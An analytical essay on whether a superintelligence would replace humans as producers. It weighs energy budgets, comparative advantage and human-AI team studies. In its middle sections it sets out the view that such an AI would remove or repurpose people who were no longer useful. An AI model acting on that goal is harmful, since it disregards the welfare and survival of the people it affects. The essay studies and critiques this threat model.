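# Would a superintelligent AI find it more efficient to replace humans as producers, and how far can such comparisons be trusted?

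## Humans as energy converters, and what "efficient" can mean

A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Writers disagree about what such a system would do with humans, and one line of argument focuses on efficiency. People turn food into thought, labour and goods. If machines could produce the same things more efficiently, an AI that cared only about the output would have no reason to keep people as producers. The question arises even for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do all the economically valuable work that people do, since AGI would already compete for every job. Whether machines would be more efficient depends partly on things that can be measured, such as how much energy a person uses, and partly on what "efficient" means.

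In physical terms, a person is an energy converter, which takes in energy in one form and gives out work, heat or information. Car engines, computer chips and cows are converters too. Converters change the form of energy but don't create it; the energy a person gets from a slice of bread came from sunlight by way of wheat. *An energy-gradient theory of embedded predictions in the brain*, a 2026 neuroscience paper, describes the same process in the brain, where food energy becomes the electrical activity of brain cells and some of it escapes as heat. An economist would call the same person a producer, who uses up resources and delivers something that others value. Upkeep is the energy and other resources that keep a worker, human or machine, alive or running.

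### The human energy budget

Carl Shulman, who researches the consequences of advanced AI, says in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* that a human brain uses 20 watts, a human body uses 100 watts, and humanity uses thousands of watts per person in total. A watt is one joule per second, so a body running at 100 watts around the clock uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, or 8.6 megajoules, which is a little under 2,100 kilocalories of food. All three of Shulman's figures are reasonable as round numbers, though the one for the body is low.

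The brain figure is standard, and *How does the brain do more with less energy?* (Wang, 2026) repeats it. Oxygen use provides an independent check, because the body burns its food with oxygen. According to the review article *Synapses*, a 70-kilogram adult at rest consumes about 250 millilitres of oxygen a minute. The brain uses about 49 of them, or about a fifth of the total, though it makes up only 2% of the body's weight. Burning food releases roughly 20 kilojoules per litre of oxygen, so the brain uses about 16 watts and the whole resting body about 83.

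The brain's 20 watts vary little with how hard a person thinks. The neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues reviewed brain-imaging studies that tracked glucose use and blood flow, and concluded that effortful tasks take only about 5% more energy than rest, as reported in Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025). At least half of the brain's energy goes to holding steady voltages across cell membranes so that neurons are ready to fire. The neuroscientist Jordan Theriault told the magazine that the brain uses most of its energy to manage the body. So nearly all of the 20 watts go to upkeep, and asking a worker to think less would save almost no energy. Some of that upkeep is regulating a heartbeat and a body temperature, which a computer does not have.

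The best evidence on the whole body's energy use comes from doubly labelled water. Volunteers drink water containing rare isotopes of hydrogen and oxygen, and researchers measure how fast each isotope leaves the body. They use the difference between the two rates to calculate how much carbon dioxide each person breathed out, and from that how much fuel the person burned. *Daily energy expenditure through the human life course* (Pontzer, Yamada and colleagues, 2021) analysed such measurements for 6,421 people in 29 countries. It found that daily expenditure in megajoules followed a power law, 0.677 × *M*^0.708, where *M* is fat-free body mass in kilograms. The formula gives about 10 megajoules a day, or 116 watts, for a person with 45 kilograms of fat-free mass, and 142 watts for a person with 60 kilograms. A person using exactly 100 watts would be a small adult with only about 37 kilograms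 of fat-free mass.

British measurements support this. In *Descriptive epidemiology of energy expenditure in the UK*, Brage, Lindsay and colleagues (2020) found peaks of 10.7 megajoules a day (124 watts) among women aged 17 to 27 and 14.4 megajoules a day (167 watts) among men aged 28 to 43. The usual figure of 100 watts is therefore between the rate at which an adult uses energy lying still and the rate going about the day. It is off by less than a factor of two, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in this debate.

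The third figure covers heating, transport, industry and everything else that people run on fuel and electricity. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts world energy supply in 2025 at 72.93 gigajoules per person, or about 2,300 watts averaged over the year. The American figure is about 8,600 watts and the African one about 450. Each figure is a total divided by population, so a child's share includes energy used by steelworks and freight ships. The figures count only commercially traded fuels, so they leave out firewood that households gather for themselves and understate energy use in poor countries.

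Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025* provides a correction in the other direction. Fossil fuels supplied 86% of that energy, and roughly two-thirds of the energy in fossil fuels is lost as heat during combustion. Allowing for this loss lowers the world average to something like 1,000 watts of useful energy.

An American's share of energy use is about 19 times an African's, yet their bodies use energy at much the same rate. *Energy expenditure and obesity across the economic spectrum* (McGrosky, Luke and colleagues, 2025), as reported by Medical Economics (2025), studied 4,213 adults in 34 populations, from hunter-gatherers to office workers in rich countries. After adjustment for body size, daily energy use differed by only 6% to 11% across the range of economic development. Biology more or less fixes the body's 100 watts, but the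 thousands of watts people use beyond that depend on wealth and habit, and people can live on far less.

Anyone comparing a person with a machine has to choose which of these figures to use. That choice sets the system boundary, which determines whether the comparison counts the brain alone, the whole body, or the person's whole way of life. Going from the brain to the whole way of life multiplies the human energy figure by more than a hundred. A reply under the online essay *Brain Efficiency* imagines an AI worker that draws 1,000 watts. This worker is 100 times less efficient than a brain, which the writer takes to run on 10 watts, but only 10 times less efficient than the whole body. It uses less than half of the 2,300 watts that support the average person's way of life. The machine needs a boundary too, because its chips need cooling and the factory that made them took energy to build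 and run. It is unfair to count housing and roads for the person but only the electricity the machine draws, and equally unfair to count everything behind the machine but only the energy the person's body uses.

### Why people cannot be a power source

*The Matrix* (1999), by the Wachowskis, made one version of the question famous but got the physics wrong. In the film, machines have conquered humanity and keep people asleep in pods, living a simulated life, while drawing heat and electricity from their bodies. The character Morpheus claims that a person generates more electricity than a 120-volt battery and more than 25,000 BTUs of heat, a claim the blogger tjards criticizes. Volts do not measure energy, so the battery comparison means little. A BTU is about 1,055 joules, and Morpheus gives no period of time for the heat. A 100-watt body needs about three days to give off 25,000 BTUs.

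The bigger problem is that the heat comes from food, which the machines would have to grow first. A body cannot create energy, so over time it gives out no more than its food contained. The science magazine Mètode points out that people cannot live on sunlight or minerals. They have to eat other organisms, and every step from plant to animal to person loses energy.

The body ultimately gives off lukewarm heat, which is nearly useless for generating power. The largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work is 1 − *T*c/*T*h, where *T*h and *T*c are the temperatures of the hot and cold sides in kelvin. With skin at 34 °C (307 K) and a room at 20 °C (293 K), the limit is under 5%. A person eating 100 watts' worth of food would thus yield less than 5 watts of electricity, before subtracting the energy used by the pods and the simulation. If the machines burned the food in a power station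 instead and lost two-thirds of the energy, they would get about 33 watts. Tapping the body's electrical activity directly would not help either, since the heart needs that energy to keep beating. Mètode recommends solar panels instead.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent writers on the dangers of AI, discuss the film in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use it as the clearest example of a wider mistake, which is to assume that an AI would keep people around because they produce something it wants. People produce heat and electricity, but there are better sources of both.

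But the film's error is about people as a source of energy, and few people earn their living by supplying energy. The screenwriter John August discusses a well-known fix to the plot, in which the machines use human brains as processors. The thermodynamic objection doesn't apply to this version, because no conservation law limits how much an answer, a repaired roof or a legal opinion may be worth compared with the food eaten by the person who produced it. The 5% limit doesn't settle whether a person is a good processor, or what to compare a person with.

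### Four measures and a small example

Thermodynamic efficiency is useful energy out divided by energy in. It suits engines, power stations and, to some extent, muscles, but not thought. Practically all of the brain's 20 watts end up as heat whether a person is proving a theorem or daydreaming, so the useful *energy* out is about zero in both cases. The same is true of a computer chip. For mental work, the sensible energy measure is output per unit of energy, such as pages translated per kilowatt-hour.

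Cost efficiency is useful output per unit of money or of some scarce resource, and it can have very little to do with energy. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, 100 watts cost one cent an hour. Shulman says in the 80,000 Hours interview that millions of Americans earn more than $100 an hour, which is more than 10,000 times the cost of that energy. The commenter who replied under *Brain Efficiency* estimates that workers cost four or five orders of magnitude more than their raw energy, and concludes that a tenfold disadvantage in energy would hardly matter to an employer.

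Efficiency can also mean output per unit of time. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a worker who draws a lot of power can still use little energy by finishing quickly. *Variational Principle of Least Psychomotor Action*, a paper on human and robot workers, treats this as the basic trade-off between brains, which draw little power but are slow, and electronic computers, which are faster but draw more.

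Finally, opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of the same resource. Measurements of electricity use don't include it, and it can reverse a ranking even when all the other measures give the same one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm needs a report translated. A human translator would take 10 hours and charge $300, which is what they could earn elsewhere in that time. The firm's only machine would take an hour, draw 2,000 watts and cost $20 to run, but the firm could use it for another job worth $500 in that hour.

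| Measure | Person | Machine | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 hours | 1 hour | machine |
| Energy, counting the body during working hours | 1 kWh | 2 kWh | person |
| Energy, counting the body around the clock | 3 kWh | 2 kWh | machine |
| Money paid out | $300 | $20 | machine |
| Value of the best other use | $300 | $500 | person |

The person uses less energy than the machine but takes longer. The two energy rows differ only in their system boundary. A translator who works eight hours a day also has to sleep and eat dinner, and counting the body's full 2.4 kilowatt-hours against those eight hours triples the energy attributed to the job. Including the translator's share of the world's energy supply as well would raise it to 72 kilowatt-hours. Speed can also change the ranking. If the machine had finished in 20 minutes, it would have used less energy than the person even under the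 narrowest boundary.

The firm should base its choice on the last row. If the machine translates the report, the firm saves the translator's $300 but gives up the $500 job. It is therefore $200 better off hiring the translator, even though the translator is slower and costs 15 times as much. This holds only while machine hours are scarce. A firm that could run a second machine for another $20 an hour would not need the translator.

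### Efficient for what

Each of these measures includes "output" or "value", and neither word has a definite meaning until someone names a goal. Quoting the neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey, Quanta Magazine reports that a neuron would transmit the most information at about 250 signals a second. Real neurons average four. That is far below the best rate for transmitting information, but much closer to the best rate for information per unit of energy, which is under 10. Padamsey's explanation is that human ancestors evolved where food was scarce.

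The same point applies to whole animals, such as the hens that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss. A hen would make a poor radiator, but humanity has no cheaper way to produce eggs, so farmers keep hens. They keep them in whatever conditions yield the most eggs for the money, which are often grim, and would keep fewer if someone found a better way to make eggs. Calling people inefficient likewise means that they take a lot of resources to produce some particular thing, and a superintelligence's goals would determine which thing.

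People who accept all of this still divide into three camps. Yudkowsky and Soares hold the replacement view, which is that a superintelligence could serve almost any goal it might have more efficiently with something other than free and healthy people. Others hold that people would remain worth employing, because even machines that were better at everything would have limited hours and would benefit from leaving some of the work to humans. A third group objects that the solution space, the set of possible ways to reach a given goal, is too large for anyone to say what a superintelligence would find in it.

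## The argument that a superintelligence would replace people

Yudkowsky and Soares state the replacement view in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: "Happy, healthy, free people aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem." They argue that even if some strange goal called for human bodies or brains, happy, healthy, free people would be a wasteful way to supply them.

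They don't lay the case out in numbered steps, and the energy figures that strengthen it come from other writers. Put together, it runs roughly like this, with the section that tests each premise in brackets:

1. A superintelligence would use whatever means served its goals at the lowest cost in resources, and it would not value people for their own sake. (Whether people who are no longer useful would be removed)
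2. For anything people can do, some other means would work at least as well, and a superintelligence would find it. (The objection that nobody can predict what an AI would find)
3. Machines could do any given amount of mental work with fewer resources than people need to do it. (Thinking: the energy cost of brains and computers)
4. The same is true of physical work. (Physical work: the energy cost of bodies and machines)
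5. The AI could make as many machines as it had uses for, so a person's work would never free up enough machine time to repay the person's upkeep. (The argument that people would remain worth employing; Whether a person's work would cover their upkeep)

Conclusion: a superintelligence would replace people as producers.

The section "How far the answer moves with the assumptions" varies the numbers behind premises 3 to 5. The conclusion is only about work. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that an AI with no use for people would not keep them alive, but that claim needs further premises about what the AI would do with the resources people live on. Someone can accept the conclusion and still expect people to live well without jobs, as Shulman does.

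### Why being useful isn't enough

Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI pioneer, believed that an AI that valued simplicity would love people because people are good at simplifying. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is a very common mistake. They see it again in the plan of Elon Musk's company xAI to build an AI that cares about truth and curiosity, on the theory that people produce truths and inspire curiosity. They repeat the argument with symmetry, a goal that nobody finds inspiring, because words like "truth" make the reasoning sound better than it is.

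An AI that valued symmetry would have better options than keeping today's people alive and free. Human bodies are roughly symmetrical, but the AI could arrange their atoms into something far more symmetrical. People also make many symmetrical objects, such as car wheels, but the AI could turn the material of human civilization into factories that make such objects faster. Even if its idea of symmetry were so odd that human bodies ranked near the top, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical person alive, or engineer improved humans, and store them wherever they needed the least space and food.

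The example shows that Schmidhuber's kind of argument works only if people are better at producing what the AI wants than anything else it could make out of the same matter and energy. Yudkowsky and Soares add that far more possible outcomes exclude people than include them. But the example assumes an AI that can easily rearrange atoms. With present technology, taking a car factory apart to make something more symmetrical would mostly produce scrap.

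Their comparison with farm animals doesn't depend on such technology. Over the past thousand years, farmers have bred hens to lay faster. They have also bred meat chickens, some of which now grow breasts so large that they cannot walk. Cattle farmers decide which animals mate because breeding affects profits. These animals are useful to people, who are much more powerful than they are, but this hasn't given them freedom or comfort. Farms that treat hens better do so because some people care about the hens as well as the eggs.

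The comparison is limited, though, because farmers still have no cheaper source of eggs than hens. Several startups are trying to make beef without cows, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect there would be many fewer cows if humanity were better at rearranging atoms. But they admit that synthetic meat is a hard engineering problem, since human chemists are only starting to catch up with natural selection. Farm animals are therefore good evidence of how an owner may treat a useful creature, but not yet evidence that the owner will replace it. An animal that turns feed into food inefficiently can still be kept for thousands of years if nobody finds anything better. The argument about people requires an AI to find a better replacement that also uses fewer resources.

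### The 100-watt floor

Grant Slatton suggested on X that biology sets people a minimum wage equal to the body's 100 watts. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo took up the idea in a comment on *What about the horses*, a blog post in which Maxwell Tabarrok argues that people would keep their economic value after AGI. Kokotajlo asked what would happen once someone could build and maintain, on 10 watts each, AI systems that were better than the best humans at everything. He allowed that such an AI might be only twice as good as the best economists but 1,000 times as good as the best programmers.

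On those numbers, the energy that keeps one economist alive would run ten AI systems, which together would do the work of twenty top economists. If the same energy ran AI programmers, they would do the work of 10,000 top programmers. Tabarrok's case depends partly on this difference, because people could take the work where they were least far behind. Kokotajlo replied that this would help only if AIs were in short supply. He argued that if the resources that feed a person could run more AIs instead, keeping the person in work would lower total output.

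Another commenter under the same post made the point about supply more concrete. Raising and training a new human worker takes about 20 years and something like $300,000, while starting another copy of an AI worker takes about 20 minutes. A person's advantage in some task would have to be large enough to make up for that difference too. (The 20 minutes assume that there is already a computer free to run the copy.)

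The economist Ben Golub objected to the phrase "minimum wage", writing that Slatton had described a cost. A commenter answered that the two have the same effect, since nobody can keep accepting pay too low to survive on.

Golub's distinction matters more than that reply suggests, because a legal minimum wage stops an employer from hiring a willing worker for less, whereas a living cost doesn't. Someone with savings or a pension could take a job that paid 50 watts' worth of food and be better off. The commenter who defended the phrase accepted this exception. The floor therefore applies to people who live on their wages alone. It would also apply if an AI already controlled all the resources, because the AI would then be supplying the food itself, and every 100 watts it used to feed a worker would be unavailable for machines.

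The floor is also very low at present. Food costs more than 100 watts of electricity, which would cost one cent an hour, but most jobs in rich countries pay many times the cost of food. The floor would start to matter if machines became so plentiful that competition pushed wages down towards the cost of running the machines. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that no economic law prevents this. Comparative advantage determines which worker should do which task, but not whether the pay will be enough to live on.

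Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* reaches a milder version of the same conclusion. Investment can add machines but not land or energy, so land and energy would become the main limits on production once technological progress slowed. The essay puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. These are its author's guesses, and they concern only wages, so people with other income could still live well.

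### A million watts per person

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman estimates how many machines there could be, assuming only that machines come to match biology. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere, thousands of times what humanity uses. Capturing 5% to 10% of it would yield 1 to 2 × 10^16 watts, or 1.25 to 2.5 million watts for each of 8 billion people, which Shulman rounds down to a million.

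If machine minds used 20 watts each, as the brain does, and human-sized robots used 100 watts each, as the body does, a million watts per living person could power either 50,000 minds or 10,000 robots. An economy that split the power evenly between them might have 25,000 minds and 5,000 robots per person.

Shulman then prices the mental work. A machine running for all 8,760 hours of the year at $100 an hour would do $876,000 worth of work, and 50,000 of them would do about $44 billion worth. (Shulman says more than $50 billion, having rounded the value of each machine's work up to a million dollars.) These sums measure how much work the machines could do. Nobody would earn them, because the price of labour would collapse long before there was so much of it.

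Machines that only matched biology's energy efficiency could still outproduce people. A machine mind at parity would use 20 watts, the same as a human brain, but a human body uses 100 watts, enough to run five such minds. Running continuously, the five would work a total of 43,800 hours a year, compared with perhaps 2,000 for a person with a full-time job. That is about 22 times as much mental work from the same energy. A robot that matched the human body at 100 watts would do about 4.4 times as much work as a person, entirely because of its longer hours. Both ratios leave out the energy needed to build, cool and repair the machines. They also leave out the energy a person uses during childhood and retirement, and counting it would favour the machines further.

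The calculation assumes that engineers can build a computer capable of human-level thought on 20 watts. Brains prove that this much power is enough, but not that engineers can match them.

The comparison supports the claim that people would hardly matter as producers, since adding one worker to 50,000 machine minds increases the supply of mental labour by only 0.002%. But the worker would also use little of the energy, since 100 watts out of a million is 0.01%, and even the 2,300 watts behind the average person's present way of life would be 0.23%. An AI that cared only about output would still save that energy, but one that cared about people even slightly could keep them with almost no effect on its other goals.

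### What people add to an AI's work

In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares also offer evidence from existing AI. They write that human-AI teams at chess beat a human alone but lose to the AI alone, and that doctors who use AI often diagnose less well than the AI does by itself. If this pattern holds generally, an AI could do better without a person even if keeping that person took no resources.

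Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have run the broadest test. They used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 experimental results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. But the teams fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure is based on only 171 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI by itself.

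The same three researchers had found a similar shortfall in 2024, in a set of 106 experiments mostly on older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that those results differed by which partner was better at the task. Teams beat the person by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. A superintelligence would be better than people at nearly every mental task, so the second figure is the relevant one, if the pattern holds for systems so far beyond those tested.

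Medicine has some of the best-designed trials. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult written kidney cases to 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists. Participants listed up to three diagnoses for each case, and without AI their lists included the right one 37.2% of the time. Those who saw suggestions from GPT-5, a 2025 model that newer ones have since overtaken, reached 57.5%. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%, so the doctors would have done better by copying its answers.

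In 178 cases in the trial, a doctor started with a wrong answer while GPT-5 had the right one, and in 93 of them the doctor stayed wrong. Doctors gave up a right answer because of a wrong suggestion once in 69 chances. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which doctors were easier to mislead. Radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong readings of mammograms.

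Other medical studies agree on the order, though the gaps vary:

- In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes, 50 physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without one. The model alone scored 16 percentage points above the unaided group.
- Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried two ways of having doctors and AI work through a diagnosis together. By Bentegeac and colleagues' account, the doctors reached 85% and 82%, against 75% with conventional resources and 90% for the AI alone.
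- Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalysed 8,723 readings of chest X-rays and possible melanomas in six settings. In all six, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone and worse than the AI alone.

This evidence supports Yudkowsky and Soares on diagnosis, but a major limitation is that the trials compare doctors with AI at only one step of a doctor's job. In the written cases, somebody had already examined the patient, ordered the tests and picked out the relevant findings.

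The chess evidence is more mixed than their summary suggests. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) recounts that human-machine teams, known as centaurs, consistently took first place in eight open tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Chess programs were already stronger than any human, so people were still adding something to these teams. By 2017, however, a program had won a similar tournament and the best centaur came third.

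To see why the advantage might fade, Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated centaurs. They paired Maia, a program that imitates strong amateurs, with a self-taught program called Leela, and had a third program choose whenever the two disagreed about a move. When Maia and Leela were about equally strong, they scored 0.40 and 0.35 points a game on their own and 0.54 together, using a chooser trained on the results of past games. As the researchers swapped in stronger versions of Leela, the gain from pairing shrank and then vanished. Even then, an idealized chooser with access to how the game would continue after each move found a few positions where Maia's move was much better, but no realistic chooser could identify them.

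Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use any program they like, shows how little people can still add to what the programs do. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* how he used to win by finding plans that were too deep for the programs of the time. Programs based on neural networks have nearly ended that. He spent 37 moves of one championship game coaxing his opponent to advance a single pawn, and still only drew. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), both of Edwards's wins were flukes, one a clerical error and the other apparently a forfeit, and only one of the remaining 120 games in the final ended in an ordinary win.

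So many draws suggest that a human partner no longer gives an advantage. They don't show that the human makes the program worse, since near-perfect play may lead to a draw whoever chooses the moves. Direct tests are also scarce. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) surveys 84 recent studies of chess and finds only seven that measure what people and AI gain from working together.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) derives that an ideally rational team of a person and an AI would never do worse than its better member, and would do strictly better unless the AI's evidence already included everything the person knew. Real teams fall short because people trust the AI too much or too little, or count the same evidence twice. In most of these experiments, the person also makes the final decision. A superintelligence deciding whether to keep human workers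 would make the final decision itself, and could ask for a person's opinion and ignore it. The losses in the trials are therefore better evidence about people supervising a better AI than about whether such an AI could learn anything from people. The replacement view depends on whether it could learn enough to justify the resources needed to support them.

### Where people still help

Adding a person does improve the result for some tasks and systems. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered just over a third of questions correctly on their own and 81.7% with several AI systems. Picking the best AI for each question with hindsight would have given only about three-quarters. Adding people made an even larger difference on the coding benchmark that Khosravi and Huo cite, where the AI alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, people alone 18.89%, and the two together 31.11%. But its designers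 built the benchmark for collaboration, and an AI that fails more than 99% of the tasks is far less capable than a superintelligence would be.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with an AI, and that they gained even on problems the AI could not solve alone. In a second set of data, where the AI only gave advice, people gained nothing on the problems the AI got wrong, so conversation seems to matter. However, the models in the main experiment date from 2024, and the gain is measured against people working alone, not against the AI alone. In the experiment behind *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, GPT-4o, one of the same models, did better alone than with a human partner.

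A person can still add a little to a very accurate AI. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* describes an AI that checks scans of unborn babies' brains for a missing bundle of nerve fibres. The AI alone was right 97% of the time. Averaging its estimate with a senior clinician's confidence gave 98.1%, although the two figures come from different sets of scans. Because the judgments were averaged, the clinician could not overrule the AI.

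Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if a superintelligence benefited from diverse advice, it wouldn't need people to provide it. It could design many AI minds that would differ from one another more than people do and take less energy to run. That fits the theory, since an adviser helps only by knowing something the AI doesn't. Whether those minds would take less energy depends on the hardware.

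A person and an AI can also divide a task between them, rather than one giving the other a second opinion. Vaccaro and colleagues found better team results where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task than where both worked on the same part. They warn that this comparison is exploratory and doesn't establish a cause. But most employers divide work among their staff, and a worker can be worth employing for the time they save a more capable colleague.

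## The argument that people would remain worth employing

The economic case for keeping people in work is that they would save machines time. An Econlib article (2026) illustrates this with the weavers of nineteenth-century Lancashire. A master could do everything an apprentice did, better and twice as fast, but left the apprentice to wind the bobbins because winding took time away from the loom. The master had an absolute advantage in both jobs, which means being able to do them with fewer resources. But the apprentice had a comparative advantage in winding, which means a lower opportunity cost, because an apprentice's time was worth little at the loom. David Ricardo turned this into a law of economics in 1817, under which two producers can both gain by specializing and trading, even if one is better at everything.

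### Hot dogs and buns

Yudkowsky clearly explains the law of comparative advantage in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), using two invented countries, though he doesn't think the law would protect people from a superintelligence.

| Hours needed for | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| 15 buns | 4 | 10 |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 3 × 6 + 2 × 4 = 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 3 × 10 + 2 × 10 = 50. With trade, Freedonia can make 60 buns and only 15 hot dogs in 16 + 9 = 25 hours, while Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns in 45 hours. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, so both countries end up with 30 of each. Freedonia has saved one hour of work and Sylvania five.

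The sums are right, and opportunity cost explains where the six hours come from. Making a hot dog takes Freedonia as long as making 2.25 buns, but takes Sylvania only as long as making 1.5. Sylvania therefore gives up fewer buns per hot dog, even though it takes longer than Freedonia to make one. Both countries gain from trading at any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog, and Yudkowsky's countries trade at two.

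Trade saves time only because those two figures differ. If Sylvania needed 15 hours for ten hot dogs, Freedonia would be 2.5 times as productive at making both foods. In either country, making a hot dog would take as long as making 2.25 buns, and trade would save neither country any time.

### When AI has something better to do

The economics blogger Noah Smith applied the law to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). Smith accepts that AI may someday be better than people at every task, but argues that people could still have well-paid jobs, many of them much like today's. According to a preface to the 2026 reprint, he claimed only that this was possible.

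In Smith's example, a given amount of compute (the computing capacity that runs AI) can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. As with the translator and the machine, the human should do the doctor's job, even though the AI is five times as productive at it, because that frees the compute for engineering.

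This works because compute limits AI but not people, whose brains and muscles don't use it. Smith also thinks the remaining jobs could pay well. In a society where AI had raised income to $10 million a person, patients might readily pay $2,000 for an appointment.

Many of Smith's readers replied that compute will become too cheap for this to matter. He answers that no amount of compute would be enough, because more AI makes society richer and a richer society finds more for AI to do. But that requires valuable uses to grow as fast as compute does. Otherwise, AI would eventually fill every engineering job worth more than $1,000 an hour, and the next unit of compute would go to medicine.

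In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Phil Trammell offers a pessimistic reading of Moore's law, the decades-long trend for computing to get cheaper, in which the value of computation halves every 18 months because people keep running out of uses for it. Patel replies that AI may have ended the pattern, since an H100, a widely used AI chip, costs more to rent than it did three years ago. That supports Smith for now, but we can't tell from three years of rental prices what would happen with a million times as much compute.

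Econlib gives a physical reason for compute to stay scarce. The features on today's chips are about 48 nanometres apart, and the smallest possible transistor gate would be 0.34 nanometres, the width of a carbon atom. Econlib concludes that density can improve only 140-fold. But 140 is a ratio of lengths. Shrinking everything 140-fold in both directions would fit almost 20,000 times as many transistors on the same chip. Cost also depends on more than density. The same article reports that the cost of running an AI as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold in two years, far more than smaller transistors could explain.

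### Energy and land

People do need energy, and Smith already treated this as the main exception in his original essay. If more energy were all it took to make more compute, he wrote, it could make economic sense to starve people in order to run more AI. The owners of AI would bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford electricity or food. Smith sees a partial precedent in India in the late 1800s, where growing cash crops for distant buyers may have worsened a famine that killed millions.

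He doubted this would happen, because governments would probably limit AI's energy use or tax its owners, and because chips require much more than energy. By a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, while energy prices have changed little.

The blogger Steve Newman challenged the second reason in an email exchange with Smith in March 2024, published as *Conversation with Noah Smith*. Newman imagined a planetary overlord who cared only about material wealth, and asked why it would feed and house people when the same land, materials and electricity could go into more chip factories and solar farms. He granted that compute is limited at any given moment, but said the overlord could keep adding to it. Rock's law didn't seem to prevent this, because even if the next generation of factories became too expensive, the overlord could build more of the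 previous one. Smith agreed about the factories, but said that whether it would be worthwhile to keep turning more resources into compute depended on the technology.

The two then agreed on four points:

1. If nature limits how efficiently anyone can turn resources into more AI, people should have plenty of work.
2. A legal limit, such as a cap on the energy that data centres use, would have the same effect.
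3. Governments could instead share out the wealth, for instance by nationalizing natural resources. People might then have no jobs but wouldn't need them.
4. If none of this happens, a large part of the population could become destitute.

Smith added that the fourth outcome also requires AI to replace every human skill. Newman doesn't expect a serious natural limit, which leaves the two political remedies.

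Smith gives these remedies more weight in his later writing. The preface to the reprint describes the essay as a case for some sort of limit on data centres, so that AI never takes too much of the energy and land that people need. In *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* (2026), Smith writes that the real danger is that people become too expensive to sustain. Data centres already use more than 7% of US electricity. He favours limiting them in the long run but opposes a ban now, because building them is what keeps the American economy growing. If people keep their jobs only because a government caps AI's resources, whether they can afford to live depends on that cap, even though comparative advantage determines which jobs they get.

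### Why people might do better than horses

Tabarrok's case depends less on limits to compute and starts from the claim that people and AIs would be imperfect substitutes. In economics, two workers are perfect substitutes only if one is better by the same factor at every task, as in the version of the hot-dog example where nobody gains from trade. Even people with and without college degrees are far from perfect substitutes. Their elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers switch between them when relative wages change, is just under 2, while that of perfect substitutes is infinite. Tabarrok reasons that AIs will differ from people more than people differ from one another.

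If so, adding AIs would let each person produce more, because people could specialize. Their pay might not rise, though. As Tabarrok admits, AI could make the goods that people produce so plentiful that prices fell faster than output rose. But people are supposed to have two advantages over the horses that engines replaced. First, they can use new tools and capital. Farmers with tractors still earn a living although food has become cheap, whereas horses couldn't use the new machines. Second, people own the AIs and would spend some of the income from them on services that other people provide. Very little of the wealth from mechanized farming was spent on anything horses could offer.

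The tractor argument is weaker for a superintelligence than for earlier machines, which needed people to operate them. An AI that could drive the tractor better than a person would also be more productive with the new tool, and the owner would have little reason to hire a person to drive.

Newman raises a related problem in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* (2024). Most jobs use some valuable input, and a worse worker gets less out of it. Nobody would want a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate, however little the human charged. An AI might also finish many jobs in less time than it would take to explain them to a person. Patel expects these problems to get worse as companies design whole production processes around AIs that think thousands of times faster than people. Trammell agrees that a human in the middle of such a process could reduce the speed or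 quality of the finished product.

Such costs could easily exceed the gains from trade. Together, Freedonia and Sylvania save six hours out of 76 by trading, so if arranging the deal and shipping the food took seven hours, they would do better not to trade.

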